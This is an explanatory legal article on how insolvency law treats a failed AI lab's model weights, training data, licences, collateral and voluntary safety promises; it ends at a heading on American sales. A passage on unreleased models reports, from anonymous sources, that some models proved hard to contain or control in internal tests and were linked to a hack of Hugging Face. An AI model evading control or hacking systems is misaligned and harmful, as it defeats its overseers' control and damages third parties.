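# What happens to an AI lab's model weights and safety commitments when the lab becomes insolvent

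## What happens when an AI developer cannot pay its debts?

A company is insolvent when it cannot pay its debts as they fall due, or when it owes more than it owns. Insolvency law then replaces its creditors' separate efforts to collect with a single process, in which someone takes control of the company's property, raises money from it and shares the money out in a fixed order. English lawyers call that person the office-holder, a term that also works for the American equivalents.

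Much of an AI developer's property consists of its models and the data used to train them. Some of those models may be dangerous if the wrong people obtain them, and the developer will usually have accepted limits on who may use them. Whether those limits still apply once the developer is insolvent depends a good deal on who takes control and where each limit came from.

### The order of payment

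All the property available to pay creditors forms the estate, and creditors file claims against it. In the United States, a bankruptcy filing triggers an automatic stay, which suspends collection, foreclosure and repossession for debts that arose before the filing, according to the U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11* guide.

A secured creditor, a lender with a claim on particular assets, takes the proceeds of those assets first. Administration expenses come next. These are the costs of running the insolvency, such as the office-holder's fees and the bills for keeping the business going. Debts given priority by statute, including some unpaid wages and taxes, follow. Ordinary creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims, and shareholders receive something only if every creditor is paid in full. The American rules are mainly in sections 507 and 726 of the Bankruptcy Code (Financial Services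 Perspectives, *Bradley's Bankruptcy Basics*, 2021).

English law follows a similar order, except that a lender with a floating charge ranks behind the expenses and the favoured debts. Many lenders hold this form of security, which covers a changing pool of assets that the company may keep using and selling until the lender enforces it.

Suppose an American lab's assets sell for $100 million. A lender with security over all the assets is owed $60 million and collects it in full. The insolvency process costs $15 million, and staff and tax authorities have priority claims of $5 million. That leaves $20 million for ordinary creditors. If they are owed $200 million, each collects ten cents on the dollar.

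Suppose the lab had promised a customer never to publish a certain model, and breaking the promise would cause the customer $1 million of loss. If the promise counts only as a provable claim, a debt that shares in the estate with the others, the customer gets about $100,000. If the cost of keeping the promise counts as an administration expense, the office-holder pays it in full. Any extra money spent on guarding the model comes out of the $20 million, which leaves less for the ordinary creditors.

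### Who takes control

The Insolvency Service's *Receivers And Administrative Receivers* (2003), part of the British government's manual for its insolvency officials, covers receivers in England. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The Bankruptcy "Players"* (1996) covers the main roles in American bankruptcy.

| Office-holder | Who appoints them | Whom they serve |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver under a loan agreement | A secured lender, generally without going to court | Chiefly that lender |
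| Court-appointed receiver | A court, usually at a creditor's request | The court, whose directions they follow |
| Administrator (England) | A court, the company or its directors, or a lender with a floating charge over the business | The creditors as a whole |
| Liquidator (England) | The shareholders and creditors, or a court | The creditors, then the shareholders if anything remains |
| Chapter 7 trustee (United States) | The United States Trustee, a Justice Department official; creditors may elect someone else | The estate and its creditors |
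| Debtor in possession (United States) | Nobody: the existing managers stay on | The estate and its creditors, as well as the company |

A receiver appointed by a lender serves the narrowest set of interests. The receiver is formally the company's agent, but the Insolvency Service describes the principal duty as managing and selling the assets in the interests of the lender. The directors stay in office and may even sue the lender in the company's name. But they cannot deal with the assets the receiver controls, so they could not simply cancel a planned sale of a model.

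Court-appointed receivers are rare in England, where creditors have cheaper remedies. American courts appoint them more readily, for lenders and sometimes for regulators.

Until 2003, a lender with a floating charge over a whole English business could appoint an "administrative receiver" to run and sell it. Section 72A of the *Insolvency Act 1986* now forbids this for charges created on or after 15 September 2003. The lender can instead appoint an administrator, and the Insolvency Service's *Appointment of administrator by the holder of a qualifying floating charge* (2013) confirms that this also requires no application to court. Unlike an administrative receiver, an administrator is an officer of the court and must act for the creditors as a whole, even when appointed by the lender.

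Schedule B1 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* puts the administrator's aims in order:

1. Rescue the company as a going concern, unless that is not reasonably practicable or the next aim would serve the creditors better.
2. Get the creditors as a whole a better result than an immediate winding-up would.
3. If neither is reasonably practicable, sell property to pay secured or preferential creditors, without unnecessary harm to the rest.

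None of these aims concerns the public, or the danger of what the company owns.

Exceptions to the ban on administrative receivers include capital-market deals involving a debt of at least £50 million and some project finance in which the funder has a right to step in and run the project. An exception could apply to a developer that paid for its data centres with a large bond issue, and its lenders could then still appoint an administrative receiver.

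Liquidators and Chapter 7 trustees wind companies up. A Chapter 7 trustee becomes the sole representative of the estate, must close it as quickly as possible, and needs specific authority to keep the business running. The trustee does not have to know anything about AI. Cases generally go to members of a local panel by blind rotation, according to the U.S. Trustee Program's *Private Trustee Information*.

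In Chapter 11, the American procedure for reorganising a business, the company becomes a "debtor in possession", which means its managers stay in charge and take on most of a trustee's duties. The court can replace them with a trustee for fraud, dishonesty, incompetence or gross mismanagement, though this is rare, according to the U.S. Courts guide. A committee, ordinarily drawn from the holders of the seven largest unsecured claims, monitors the managers. The people who wrote an AI developer's safety policies may therefore still be running the company, but they now also answer to its creditors and must weigh those policies against what the creditors stand to recover.

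### What the weights are, and why publishing them is final

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in files. *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, a guide by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes weights as the numeric parameters that encode a model's capabilities. Training starts from more or less arbitrary values. The developer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures how far its outputs are from the ones wanted, and adjusts the weights slightly. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it.

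Training datasets are the material the model learned from: text, images, code, conversations with users, and labels or ratings that people added. Some of it belongs to the developer, and much of it is licensed from others. Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset*, another law firm's article, adds the company's internal messages, code repositories and customer-service logs, which conventional advisers might overlook but other AI developers will pay for as training material. It puts the investment in a single heavily customised language model at up to tens of millions of dollars, and suggests that the model may be the most valuable asset in the estate.

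Customers of a commercial AI service normally do not receive the weights. They send requests to the developer's servers, and the developer can filter the requests, cut off a customer or switch the model off. Publishing the weights ends this control, because everyone who downloads them has a complete working copy that does not depend on those servers. They can copy it again at almost no cost and retrain the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests. The developer can take down its download page, but it cannot delete the copies other people hold, and a court can give orders only to people it can identify.

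Insolvency law mostly deals with mistakes by reversing them, as when a court makes a buyer return a building, or by compensation, as when a careless receiver has to pay the creditors. Neither remedy can undo the publication of model weights. Selling the weights to one buyer is less drastic than publishing them, because it adds only one holder, who can accept conditions on use and security. But if that buyer publishes the files, or a thief copies them during the sale and posts them, the result is the same as if the office-holder had published them.

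### Three kinds of safety obligation

A safety obligation is any duty to limit the risks of a model. A lab might have a duty not to publish a model's weights because a statute forbids it, because a contract forbids it, or because the lab publicly said it would not. Insolvency affects these three duties very differently, even if their wording is identical.

An office-holder often has to obey statutes and regulations while handling the insolvent company's property. The U.S. Department of Justice outline cites a 1986 Supreme Court decision, *Midlantic*, for the rule that a Chapter 7 trustee must comply with various health and safety regulations. How far that rule would apply to an AI model depends on what the relevant statute requires and whom it binds.

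Contracts and court orders bind the company to a particular party, such as a customer, a data supplier, a cloud provider or an opponent in a lawsuit. Licences for openly published models are a common example. Baker Donelson points out that many of them allow continued use only if the user obeys usage restrictions. An American office-holder may "reject" a contract that burdens the estate. The other party can then claim damages, and in the example above it would receive ten cents on the dollar. A court order is harder to escape because the court can punish disobedience.

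Voluntary promises include published safety policies, statements to the press and internal rules about releases. An Anthropic spokesperson made one in November 2026, saying "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Axios). The statement names no one who could enforce it and sets no test for when it applies. If an office-holder ignored such a promise, there might be no one with standing to complain, even as a creditor.

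### The AI companies that have failed

No frontier lab (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability) has gone through insolvency. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (June 2026) reported virtually no bankruptcy cases that gave guidance on AI assets.

The best-known failure is Builder.ai, a British startup that sold AI-assisted app building and was once valued at about $1.5 billion. Viola Credit had lent it $50 million. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reports that in May 2025 Viola took $37 million from the company's accounts, leaving it with $5 million. Builder.ai filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy in Delaware on 2 June. Bloomberg Law's *Builder.ai Files for Bankruptcy After Creditors Seize Accounts* (2025) adds that the company had overstated its projected 2024 sales by 300%. The Stack's *Chief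 Wizard's unicorn AI startup collapses completely* reports that it owed $85 million to Amazon and $30 million to Microsoft.

The Builder.ai case settled little about AI assets, because it centred on alleged fraud and on whether the company had much AI at all. It does show how disorderly a collapse across two countries can be. BusinessCloud reported that two months after the American filing, the company still had no administrator in Britain, so around 200 former staff there could not claim state redundancy support.

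Smaller companies have been through most of the other procedures:

- Humn.ai, a London insurance business that priced vehicle cover with real-time data, spent two years in administration, from December 2023 to December 2025, according to PwC's *Humn.ai Limited*.
- Moat Builders Artificial Intelligence, a small English software company, went into liquidation in January 2026. The Gazette's *Appointment of Liquidators* (2026) records that its members and creditors chose the liquidators.
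- iLearningEngines filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware in December 2024. It could not find new finance and dismissed all its employees on 14 February 2025. ElevenFlo's *iLearningEngines bankruptcy* dates the switch to Chapter 7, which brought in a trustee, to 6 March.

In the iLearningEngines case, the trustee arrived nearly three weeks after the staff were dismissed. A lab in the same position would have had no employees watching who copied its weights during that time.

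The chatbot company Character.AI is a closer parallel. It has been a debtor in possession since 12 October 2026, and its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes selling or licensing all or substantially all of its assets.

Legal commentary has mostly focused on companies other than frontier labs. *AI Assets in Bankruptcy*, a February 2026 article for insolvency practitioners by Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues, analyses a company that customises someone else's model and a company that only buys access to one. It deliberately leaves out companies that both develop a model and provide it to others, as frontier labs do.

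### Unreleased models

That gap matters more because of the models frontier labs now hold. More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. They said the models had proved difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training altogether.

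The sources are anonymous, and their account is about two companies that are still in business. But the companies' replies are consistent with that account. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, and Mills attributes the hacking of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to unreleased models as well. The weights of such a model would probably be the asset buyers would pay most for, and the one the lab's own researchers least wanted to leave its control. If the lab had kept the model back by choice, with no statute or contract requiring it, only a voluntary promise would stand in the way of an office-holder selling the weights to the highest bidder.

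## Are model weights property, and who owns them when the company fails?

An office-holder can sell only what the company had. Model weights have no ownership register like the one that usually settles who owned a building, and none of the usual forms of intellectual property fits them neatly. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, starts from the position that no single right covers an AI system. Copyright may protect the code and patents may protect some of the methods, while the weights, datasets and prompts depend on trade-secret law.

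A property right in the weights matters most when a copy leaks, because it lets the company sue a stranger who copies them. Without that right, the company may have a claim only against people who had an agreement with it.

### Copyright

Copyright would suit a lab best, because it binds people who never dealt with the lab and still applies after the weights leak. But American copyright requires a human author, and *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights probably lack one. Engineers choose the data and the method, but the training process sets the individual numbers. The U.S. Copyright Office has compared a person who prompts an image generator to a client instructing a commissioned artist, and Henderson and Lemley think the comparison fits the engineers too. They also argue that weights are in essence a procedure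 for turning inputs into outputs, and American copyright does not cover procedures or methods of operation.

Compiled software, like model weights, is a long string of numbers that hardly anyone can read, yet copying it infringes copyright. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* mentions this parallel and the possibility that a team's overall control of training makes its members authors. The parallel is imperfect because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no equivalent source text. Henderson and Lemley's case against copyright in weights seems stronger, though it remains a prediction about what courts would decide.

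*Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) treats authorship as an open question and considers whether copyright in the training set could carry over to the weights, if they are a compressed version of it. That would do little for the lab's creditors, since much of the copyright would belong to the writers and artists whose work the lab used. In *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), the High Court in London held at first instance that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy, because they did not store the photographs.

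English law, unlike American law, allows copyright in a work that a computer generates with no human author. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats the person who made the arrangements necessary to create the work as its author, which for weights would be the lab. The work must still be original, however, and it is doubtful that a file of automatically adjusted numbers meets that test.

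### Trade secrets

The law firm WilmerHale (2024) points out that trade-secret protection does not depend on a human creator. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information qualifies if it is valuable because others do not know it and cannot readily work it out by proper means, and if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. English regulations from 2018 contain a similar test. Mayer Brown, another law firm, says trade secrets also have the advantage of clearer ownership than copyright and patents, where the use of AI can make it hard to identify the author or inventor.

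Closed models fit the test well. WIPO's *Developing and protecting AI systems*, guidance from the United Nations' intellectual property agency, suggests that secrecy works best when only a system's outputs leave the company.

Trade-secret law protects model weights only while they remain secret. If an employee copies the weights and posts them online, the lab can sue the employee and anyone who took the files knowing, or having reason to know, that they were stolen. If the lab acts quickly, a court may order those people to delete their copies. Once the files have spread widely, they are no longer secret, and the lab has no trade-secret claim against people who download them later.

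In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets can be property, but said that an owner loses that property by disclosing them to people with no duty to keep them confidential. A California appeal court reached a similar result in 2004, when it reversed an order against publishing a DVD-unlocking program that had already spread across the internet.

A leak could therefore destroy most of the estate's rights in its most valuable asset within days. This gives the office-holder a financial reason to maintain access controls, regardless of their views on AI safety. A lab that stops paying for those controls may fail the "reasonable measures" test before anyone copies the weights. But an office-holder can preserve secrecy and still sell copies to several buyers under confidentiality agreements, and each buyer is another place from which the weights could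 leak.

### Database rights and contracts

EU law gives a separate right to anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents of a database. The European Court of Justice counts money spent on collecting existing material but not money spent on creating new material. This makes the right harder to claim for weights, because training creates them. Wolters Kluwer suggests that training could instead be seen as a way of organising existing material, since weights represent information that was already in the training data. Dreyfus (2026), a French intellectual property firm, concludes that a trained model is neither a protected database nor a copyright work.

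The EU database right belongs only to makers based in the EU, so an American lab could not claim it even if weights qualified. Britain has had its own version for British makers since Brexit, and the United States has no equivalent. Training datasets are more likely to qualify than weights, because their makers collected existing material.

Contracts fill part of the gap, but they bind only the people who agree to them. If a buyer promises an office-holder not to publish the weights, that promise binds the buyer but not someone who later obtains the files from the buyer. The seller would need trade-secret law or copyright to stop that person from publishing them.

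Licences for openly published weights are even weaker. Henderson and Lemley point out that such licences normally rely on copyright, so a user who ignores the conditions loses permission to copy and becomes an infringer. Without copyright, the developer has at most a claim for breach of contract, and some American courts refuse to enforce contract terms against copying material that copyright does not protect. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued for damages or an injunction to enforce its terms of use, although people had broken them openly and often.

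### How insolvency law defines property

A trustee can take charge of a company's model weights before a bankruptcy court decides how to classify them. Under section 541 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, the estate includes all the debtor's legal and equitable interests in property, wherever they are and whoever holds them. That covers confidential information, contract rights, the disks the company owns and its right to sue for theft.

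The broad definition does not strengthen the company's underlying rights. Chafetz and colleagues write that bankruptcy gives the debtor in possession no more rights than the company already had. If the lab could not have sued a stranger who downloaded a leaked model, its trustee cannot either.

Section 436 of the UK's Insolvency Act 1986 is just as broad. It covers money, goods, land, legal claims and "every description of property wherever situated", as well as interests arising out of property. The Court of Appeal has applied it to a waste-management licence. But the definition is circular, since it defines property as every kind of property, and English courts have long doubted that information is property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), the court held that a student who took an exam paper to read the questions had not stolen the information in it. English law protects confidential information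 mainly by enforcing the duties of people who receive it in confidence.

English law traditionally recognised only two classes of personal property. "Things in possession" are physical objects, and "things in action" are rights, such as debts, that the holder can enforce only by suing. A digital file does not obviously belong to either class. Under the Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025, people can have property rights in a thing even if it belongs to neither class. The Act leaves the courts to decide what qualifies.

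The Act removes one objection to treating weights as property, but they may still fail to qualify. The Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, looked for assets that are "rivalrous", meaning that one person's use prevents another's. A bitcoin is rivalrous because its owner cannot spend it twice, but any number of people can run identical copies of a model's weights at once.

An English administrator can probably sell model weights even if they are not property. In *Re Keene* (1922), the Court of Appeal required a bankrupt to disclose secret formulae to his trustee. An administrator could similarly give a buyer a copy of the weights, transfer the company's rights against people who owe it a duty of confidence, and promise that the company will keep no copy. The buyer would get most of what an owner has, but not a secure claim against strangers.

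### Who has the files

Storing a lab's weights does not make a cloud provider their owner, but the provider controls the machines and often the accounts through which the lab reaches its files. An insolvency office-holder can therefore have a strong claim to the weights but be unable to access them.

A warehouse can usually hold goods until their owner pays for storage, but a cloud provider in England would need a clause in its contract to claim a similar right over a lab's model weights. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused such a right to a company that managed a publisher's subscriber database, because English law does not treat electronic data as something a person can possess.

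Unlike someone who sells a machine, a lab that sells its weights still has working copies on its servers, in its backups and perhaps on employees' computers. The buyer ends up with the only copy if someone finds and deletes the others and no partner has a licence to keep one.

Many companies also build on weights that someone else trained. The Llama 3 licence, which Henderson and Lemley quote, gives users ownership of their modifications, subject to Meta's ownership of the original. An insolvent company that customised Llama 3 could sell its changes, but the buyer would need its own permission to use the underlying model. Most buyers could get this by downloading Llama 3 and accepting the licence, but businesses that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out would need a separate agreement with Meta.

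Privately negotiated licences are harder to transfer to a buyer, because the lab may need the licensor's consent. American bankruptcy law normally overrides clauses that forbid a company to transfer a contract, but section 365(c)(1) makes an exception where other law would excuse the licensor from dealing with a substitute. Courts have applied this exception to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences.

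It may even be unable to keep the licence for itself. Morgan Lewis sets out the split between the courts:

| Courts | Can the insolvent company keep a licence it may not transfer? |
|---|---|
| Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits | Not without consent, even if it has no plan to transfer the licence |
| First and Fifth Circuits | Yes, unless it actually intends to transfer the licence |
| Bankruptcy court in the Southern District of New York | A debtor in possession can, but a trustee cannot |

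Many large companies file for bankruptcy in Delaware, which is in the Third Circuit. A lab that files there could lose its license to a base model it depends on, even if it planned to stay in business.

The doubts about copyright could help the lab here, because if base weights have no copyright, the licensor loses one reason for invoking the exception. The licensor could still argue that a licence of confidential information is equally personal.

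### What a licensee keeps

Section 365(n) deals with the reverse case, where the insolvent company granted the licence. Congress added it in 1988 so that a bankrupt licensor could not deprive its licensees of technology they depended on. It covers "intellectual property" as the Bankruptcy Code defines it. Morgan Lewis notes that the definition includes trade secrets, so a licence of secret weights can qualify even if copyright does not protect them.

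If the office-holder rejects the licence, the licensee can choose between two courses:

- Treat the licence as over and claim damages, usually as an ordinary creditor.
- Keep its rights as they stood just before the bankruptcy, for the rest of the licence term and any extension the contract allows. It must go on paying royalties, and it may not deduct its losses from them.

A licensee that keeps its rights can also demand a copy of the weights from the office-holder if the contract entitles it to one. Until the office-holder decides whether to reject the licence, the licensee can ask it in writing either to perform the contract or to hand over the licensed material.

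The partner cannot insist on most of the lab's other promises. If the lab had agreed to supply security updates, retrain the model or watch for misuse, the office-holder can stop doing so. The partner may then go on running an old model that nobody maintains. The limits on the licence survive because the partner keeps only the rights it already had, so a partner with the right to run the model internally does not gain the right to publish it.

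Customers who use the model through the lab's servers are in a weaker position. The Supreme Court held in *Mission Product Holdings v. Tempnology* (2019) that rejecting a contract in bankruptcy breaches it without cancelling rights already granted, but these customers have little to keep once the servers stop.

The buyer in a free-and-clear sale may also argue that it took the weights free of the licence. In *Crumbs Bake Shop* (2014), a New Jersey bankruptcy court rejected that argument, holding that a sale did not end licensees' rights without their consent. Other courts have given tenants less protection in comparable disputes over land. A careful licensee would object before the sale instead of relying on *Crumbs* afterwards.

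### Training datasets

A lab may own the selection and labels in a training dataset but hold only a licence for the text itself. If the licence forbids transfer, the office-holder may be able to sell the labels but not the text. If the lab copied public web pages without a licence, there is no contract to transfer, but the copying may lead to a copyright claim.

Some data licences also restrict commercial use of anything the licensee makes with the data. Chafetz and colleagues say courts have not yet directly addressed how such a clause applies to AI training. If a court enforced one against a model, the data supplier could have a say in the sale of its weights. A buyer will therefore want to know which datasets were used to train each version of the model, and a lab that kept poor records may get a lower price for its weights even if they work well.

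The people described in a dataset do not own it, but privacy law may give them rights to see their data or have it deleted, and those rights continue after a sale. Regulators have also sometimes ordered companies that collected data unlawfully to destroy both the data and the models trained on it.

### Borrowing against the weights

A lender can take model weights as collateral without holding them. Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every American state has adopted with some variations, has a catch-all category called "general intangibles" that includes software and most other non-physical property. The lab signs an agreement describing the collateral, and the lender advances the money and files a short public notice in the state where the lab is incorporated. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its filing to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as its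 state of incorporation, so a lender to Anthropic would file there.

A lender that takes registered copyrights as collateral must make a separate filing at the U.S. Copyright Office. This is unlikely to matter for weights, but it may matter for the software sold with them. Recent amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code also let lenders take "control" of some digital assets. Control requires an exclusive power over the asset, which is hard to show for a file that others can copy.

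A lender's security interest covers only the lab's own rights in the model. Chafetz and colleagues warn that companies with divided or uncertain ownership of their AI assets may struggle to borrow during a Chapter 11 case. Retraining can also make it unclear what the security covers. Under section 552 of the Bankruptcy Code, a lender's existing security generally does not reach property the company acquires after filing, unless it is proceeds of the earlier collateral. If the lab trains an improved version during the case, the lender will argue that it is the old model in altered form, while the other creditors will argue that it is a new asset.

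English lenders use a charge over the weights, which they must register at Companies House within 21 days. If the lab can keep altering and licensing the weights without the lender's permission, a court will probably treat the charge as a floating charge, which ranks below a fixed charge.

### What frontier labs have pledged

Frontier labs have borrowed heavily, much of it to pay for computers. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement under which Broadcom, a chip company, accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes in place of rent for equipment. The notes normally carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash. An Anthropic subsidiary owes the rent, but the note agreement is with Anthropic itself. Broadcom could therefore have a claim against the parent as well as a right to recover its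 chips from the subsidiary.

Anthropic also filed a credit agreement, and Outlook Business reported that it was seeking a credit line of more than $10 billion. Whether Anthropic has pledged its weights depends on the collateral terms and on which company in the group owns the weights, so the existence and size of these debts don't show that it has.

Elon Musk's xAI pledged collateral to its lenders. Davis Polk's *xAI $2 billion term loan facility* describes a "first-lien" loan, which gave the lenders first claim on whatever assets secured it. xAI also sold $3 billion of secured notes paying 12.5% interest, according to Davis Polk's *xAI $3 billion senior secured notes offering*. It is unclear from the word "secured" whether the collateral included the weights of Grok, xAI's main model, or only assets such as equipment and bank accounts.

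Those loans have since been repaid. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's X, xAI to Repay $17.5 Billion Debt as SpaceX IPO Nears* (2026) reported plans to repay the debts of xAI and the social network X in full. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI, did so with a $20 billion bridge loan, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX used a $20 billion bridge loan to slash Musk's debt costs*. Pau and Weinberg reported in The Information that SpaceX still owed $4.5 billion under a lease of chips and other equipment for xAI. Such a lease lets the owner reclaim the hardware, but does not by itself give the owner any right to the model running on it.

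### The day a lab fails

The lab from the earlier example owes $60 million to a lender with security over all its assets, including the weights. It also owes $20 million for past service to the cloud provider that stores the weights. A partner pays the lab $1 million a month to run its own copy and has promised not to publish it. The lab files for Chapter 11.

| Party | What it can do that day | What it cannot do without the court's permission |
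|---|---|---|
| The lab's managers | Go on using the weights in the ordinary business and prepare a sale | Sell the weights outright |
| Cloud provider | Charge for new service and claim the $20 million as an ordinary creditor | Delete the files, or cut off service to collect the old debt |
| Partner | Go on running its copy and ask in writing for anything else the licence entitles it to | Cancel the licence merely because the lab is bankrupt |
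| Lender | Ask the court to protect the value of its security | Seize the weights or sell them |

The lender has more influence than the table shows. The partner's monthly payments are income from the lender's collateral, so the lab cannot spend them without the lender's consent or a court order. If the lab needs that money to pay its security staff, the lender has influence over their pay from the first day.

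The cloud provider could also lock the lab out of its account without deleting anything. In *City of Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), a case about impounded cars, the Supreme Court held that merely keeping a debtor's property does not breach the part of the automatic stay that forbids taking control of it. If the provider had locked the account before the bankruptcy filing, the lab might need a separate court order to get back in. Until then, its managers could not check who else had access.

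If the lab misses its payments but does not file for bankruptcy, there is no automatic stay. The cloud provider can then suspend the account if its contract allows, and the lender can foreclose and sell the weights without going to court. The sale must be commercially reasonable, but that test covers how the lender conducts the sale, not who should have the model. Under Article 9, the partner's licence survives the lender's claim if it is non-exclusive and was granted in good faith in the normal course of business.

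In England, the lender could appoint an administrator the same day, but this would suspend enforcement of its security. The cloud provider could not demand payment of the old debt as a condition of storing the data, though it could ask the administrator to guarantee new bills personally. The partner would have less protection than under US law, because English law has no equivalent of section 365(n). A copyright licence binds most later owners of the copyright, but no statute gives a licence of confidential information the same effect. If the weights are protected only as confidential information, the partner's right to keep using its copy may depend on what the administrator persuades the buyer to accept.

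## What does the duty to get the best price require?

When an office-holder sells a model, the highest offer may well be one that puts no limits on what the buyer can do with the weights. England, Canada, Australia and the United States all require the office-holder to try for a good price, but none requires always accepting the highest offer. The office-holder therefore has some room to prefer a careful buyer, mostly on commercial grounds.

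### English receivers

A lender that sells a borrower's property in England must take reasonable care over the price, and so must a receiver it appoints. In the leading case, *Cuckmere Brick v Mutual Finance* (1971), a lender's agents advertised a building plot without mentioning its planning permission for flats. The Court of Appeal held that a lender must take reasonable precautions to obtain the property's true market value on the date it decides to sell.

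A receiver could make the same mistake with a model by leaving one of its abilities out of the sale documents. If the model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, some bidders will pay more for it, and a receiver who doesn't disclose that ability risks a claim.

The lender can time the sale to suit itself, even if the market is poor and waiting would bring in more. In *Bell v Long & Ors* (2008), the High Court of England and Wales gave receivers similar freedom over the method of sale. HSBC's receivers were selling four office buildings in Bolton, which their agents had valued at £955,000 if sold one by one. About a week after the brochures went out, the agents recommended accepting £730,000 for all four, and further bidding raised the price to £775,000. By August 2001, a little over a year later, the buyer had resold the buildings for £1.135 million. The company's main shareholder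 sued and lost. The judge held that the receivers could prefer a certain sale to the possibility of a higher return.

Receivers do not have to improve what they sell. In *Silven Properties Ltd v Royal Bank of Scotland Plc* (2003), receivers began seeking planning permission for some of the 33 mortgaged properties, then stopped and sold the properties as they were. The Court of Appeal held that they were entitled to do so. By the same reasoning, a receiver need not finish safety testing a model, or retrain it to refuse dangerous requests, even if the work would raise the price.

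However, a receiver who keeps the business open must run it competently. *Medforth v Blake & Ors* (1999) concerned a large pig farm. The farmer alleged that for about four years his receivers made no attempt to get feed discounts worth about £1,000 a week. The Court of Appeal held that the receivers could have closed the farm, but that if they ran it they owed the farmer reasonable care as well as honesty. The judge gave the example of receivers who fed the pigs only once a week. He thought they should be liable to the farmer for the dead pigs, as well as being in trouble with the RSPCA, an animal-welfare charity. A receiver who ran a lab and carelessly let its weights leak could likewise owe compensation for the lost value, while other laws would cover any harm to the public.

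The main obstacle to accepting less money for the sake of safety is the rule that a receiver must use their powers in good faith for the purpose of getting the debt repaid. The Privy Council, a London court that hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries, stated this rule in *Downsview Nominees Ltd v First City Corporation Ltd* (1992). Good motives are not a complete defence. Estates Gazette's *Devon Commercial Property Ltd v Barnett and another* reports a ruling that a receiver can breach the duty of good faith through an improper motive without being dishonest.

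Selling with mixed motives carries less legal risk. In *Meretz Investments v ACP* (2006), the High Court held that a lender's sale was not improper if recovering the debt was genuinely one of its purposes. A receiver can therefore hope that the weights go to a safe buyer, as long as they are also trying to repay the lender and take proper care over the price.

### Administrators

An English administrator must first try to rescue the company, which could leave the weights with the people who wrote the lab's safety rules. The official notes to the *Enterprise Act 2002* explain that rescue means saving the company with as much of its business as possible. But Schedule B1 of the *Insolvency Act 1986* puts a better result for the creditors ahead of rescue, so the administrator has to sell the weights if a rival offers enough to leave creditors better off than a rescue would.

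An administrator selling assets must take the care that an ordinary, skilled insolvency practitioner would take. Mondaq's *Administrator breach of duty claim* describes a dispute over an unfinished property development, which the administrators sold for £77.4 million. The liquidators who took over argued that this was £37 million too low, and that the administrators should have borrowed up to £400 million to complete the project. The judge rejected their claim, saying the duty was to take reasonable care to get the best price in the circumstances as the administrator reasonably perceived them. An administrator who has good reason to think a bidder will fail to pay can therefore discount that bid, even if the bidder would have paid.

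Administrators have less freedom than receivers to put one lender first. The law firm Pinsent Masons, discussing *Davey v Money* (2018), explains that an administrator can settle for repaying the secured lender only if they think nothing better is reasonably practicable. This rule affects the choice between a safe offer that repays the lender and a riskier one that might leave something for everyone else.

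### Canada and Australia

Canadian courts apply a test from *Royal Bank v. Soundair* (1991), an Ontario appeal that Dentons' *Book of Authorities* (2017) reprints. A court reviewing a receiver's sale considers:

- whether the receiver made a sufficient effort to get the best price and did not act improvidently
- the interests of all parties
- the efficacy and integrity of the process for obtaining offers
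- whether there was any unfairness in that process.

By March 1991, the receiver in *Soundair* had spent ten months trying to sell Air Toronto, a small airline, and had two offers. It accepted the one from subsidiaries of Canadian Airlines because the other, from a company formed by Air Canada and some of the secured creditors, contained an unacceptable condition. The losing bidder then removed the condition, and all the secured creditors with an interest in the airline supported its new offer. The Court of Appeal still approved the original sale. It held that a later bid matters only if it is high enough to suggest that the receiver sold improvidently.

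A receiver who signs with a careful buyer after a proper search therefore has a good defence if a careless buyer later offers somewhat more. In referring to "all parties", the court was concerned with the people involved in the insolvency, including the buyer who had negotiated in good faith, and not with the public. The *Soundair* test was still in use when the law firm BLG (2018) wrote about a judge applying it to a disputed property sale.

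Australia sets out the duty in section 420A of the *Corporations Act 2001*. "Controllers", who include receivers and lenders that take possession, must take all reasonable care to sell property for at least its market value, if it has one, and otherwise for the best price reasonably obtainable in the circumstances. Companies sell frontier models so rarely that a court might have trouble finding a market value.

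In an Australian appeal over assets that were valuable to only one man, the court said that reasonable care does not always require an open-market sale, because the steps needed depend on the asset, according to the law firm Cooper Grace Ward (2015). A private sale to one of the few companies able to run a large model could therefore be acceptable. According to Mondaq's *Duties of a liquidator when selling company property*, liquidators fall outside section 420A and generally have more latitude.

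### American bankruptcy sales

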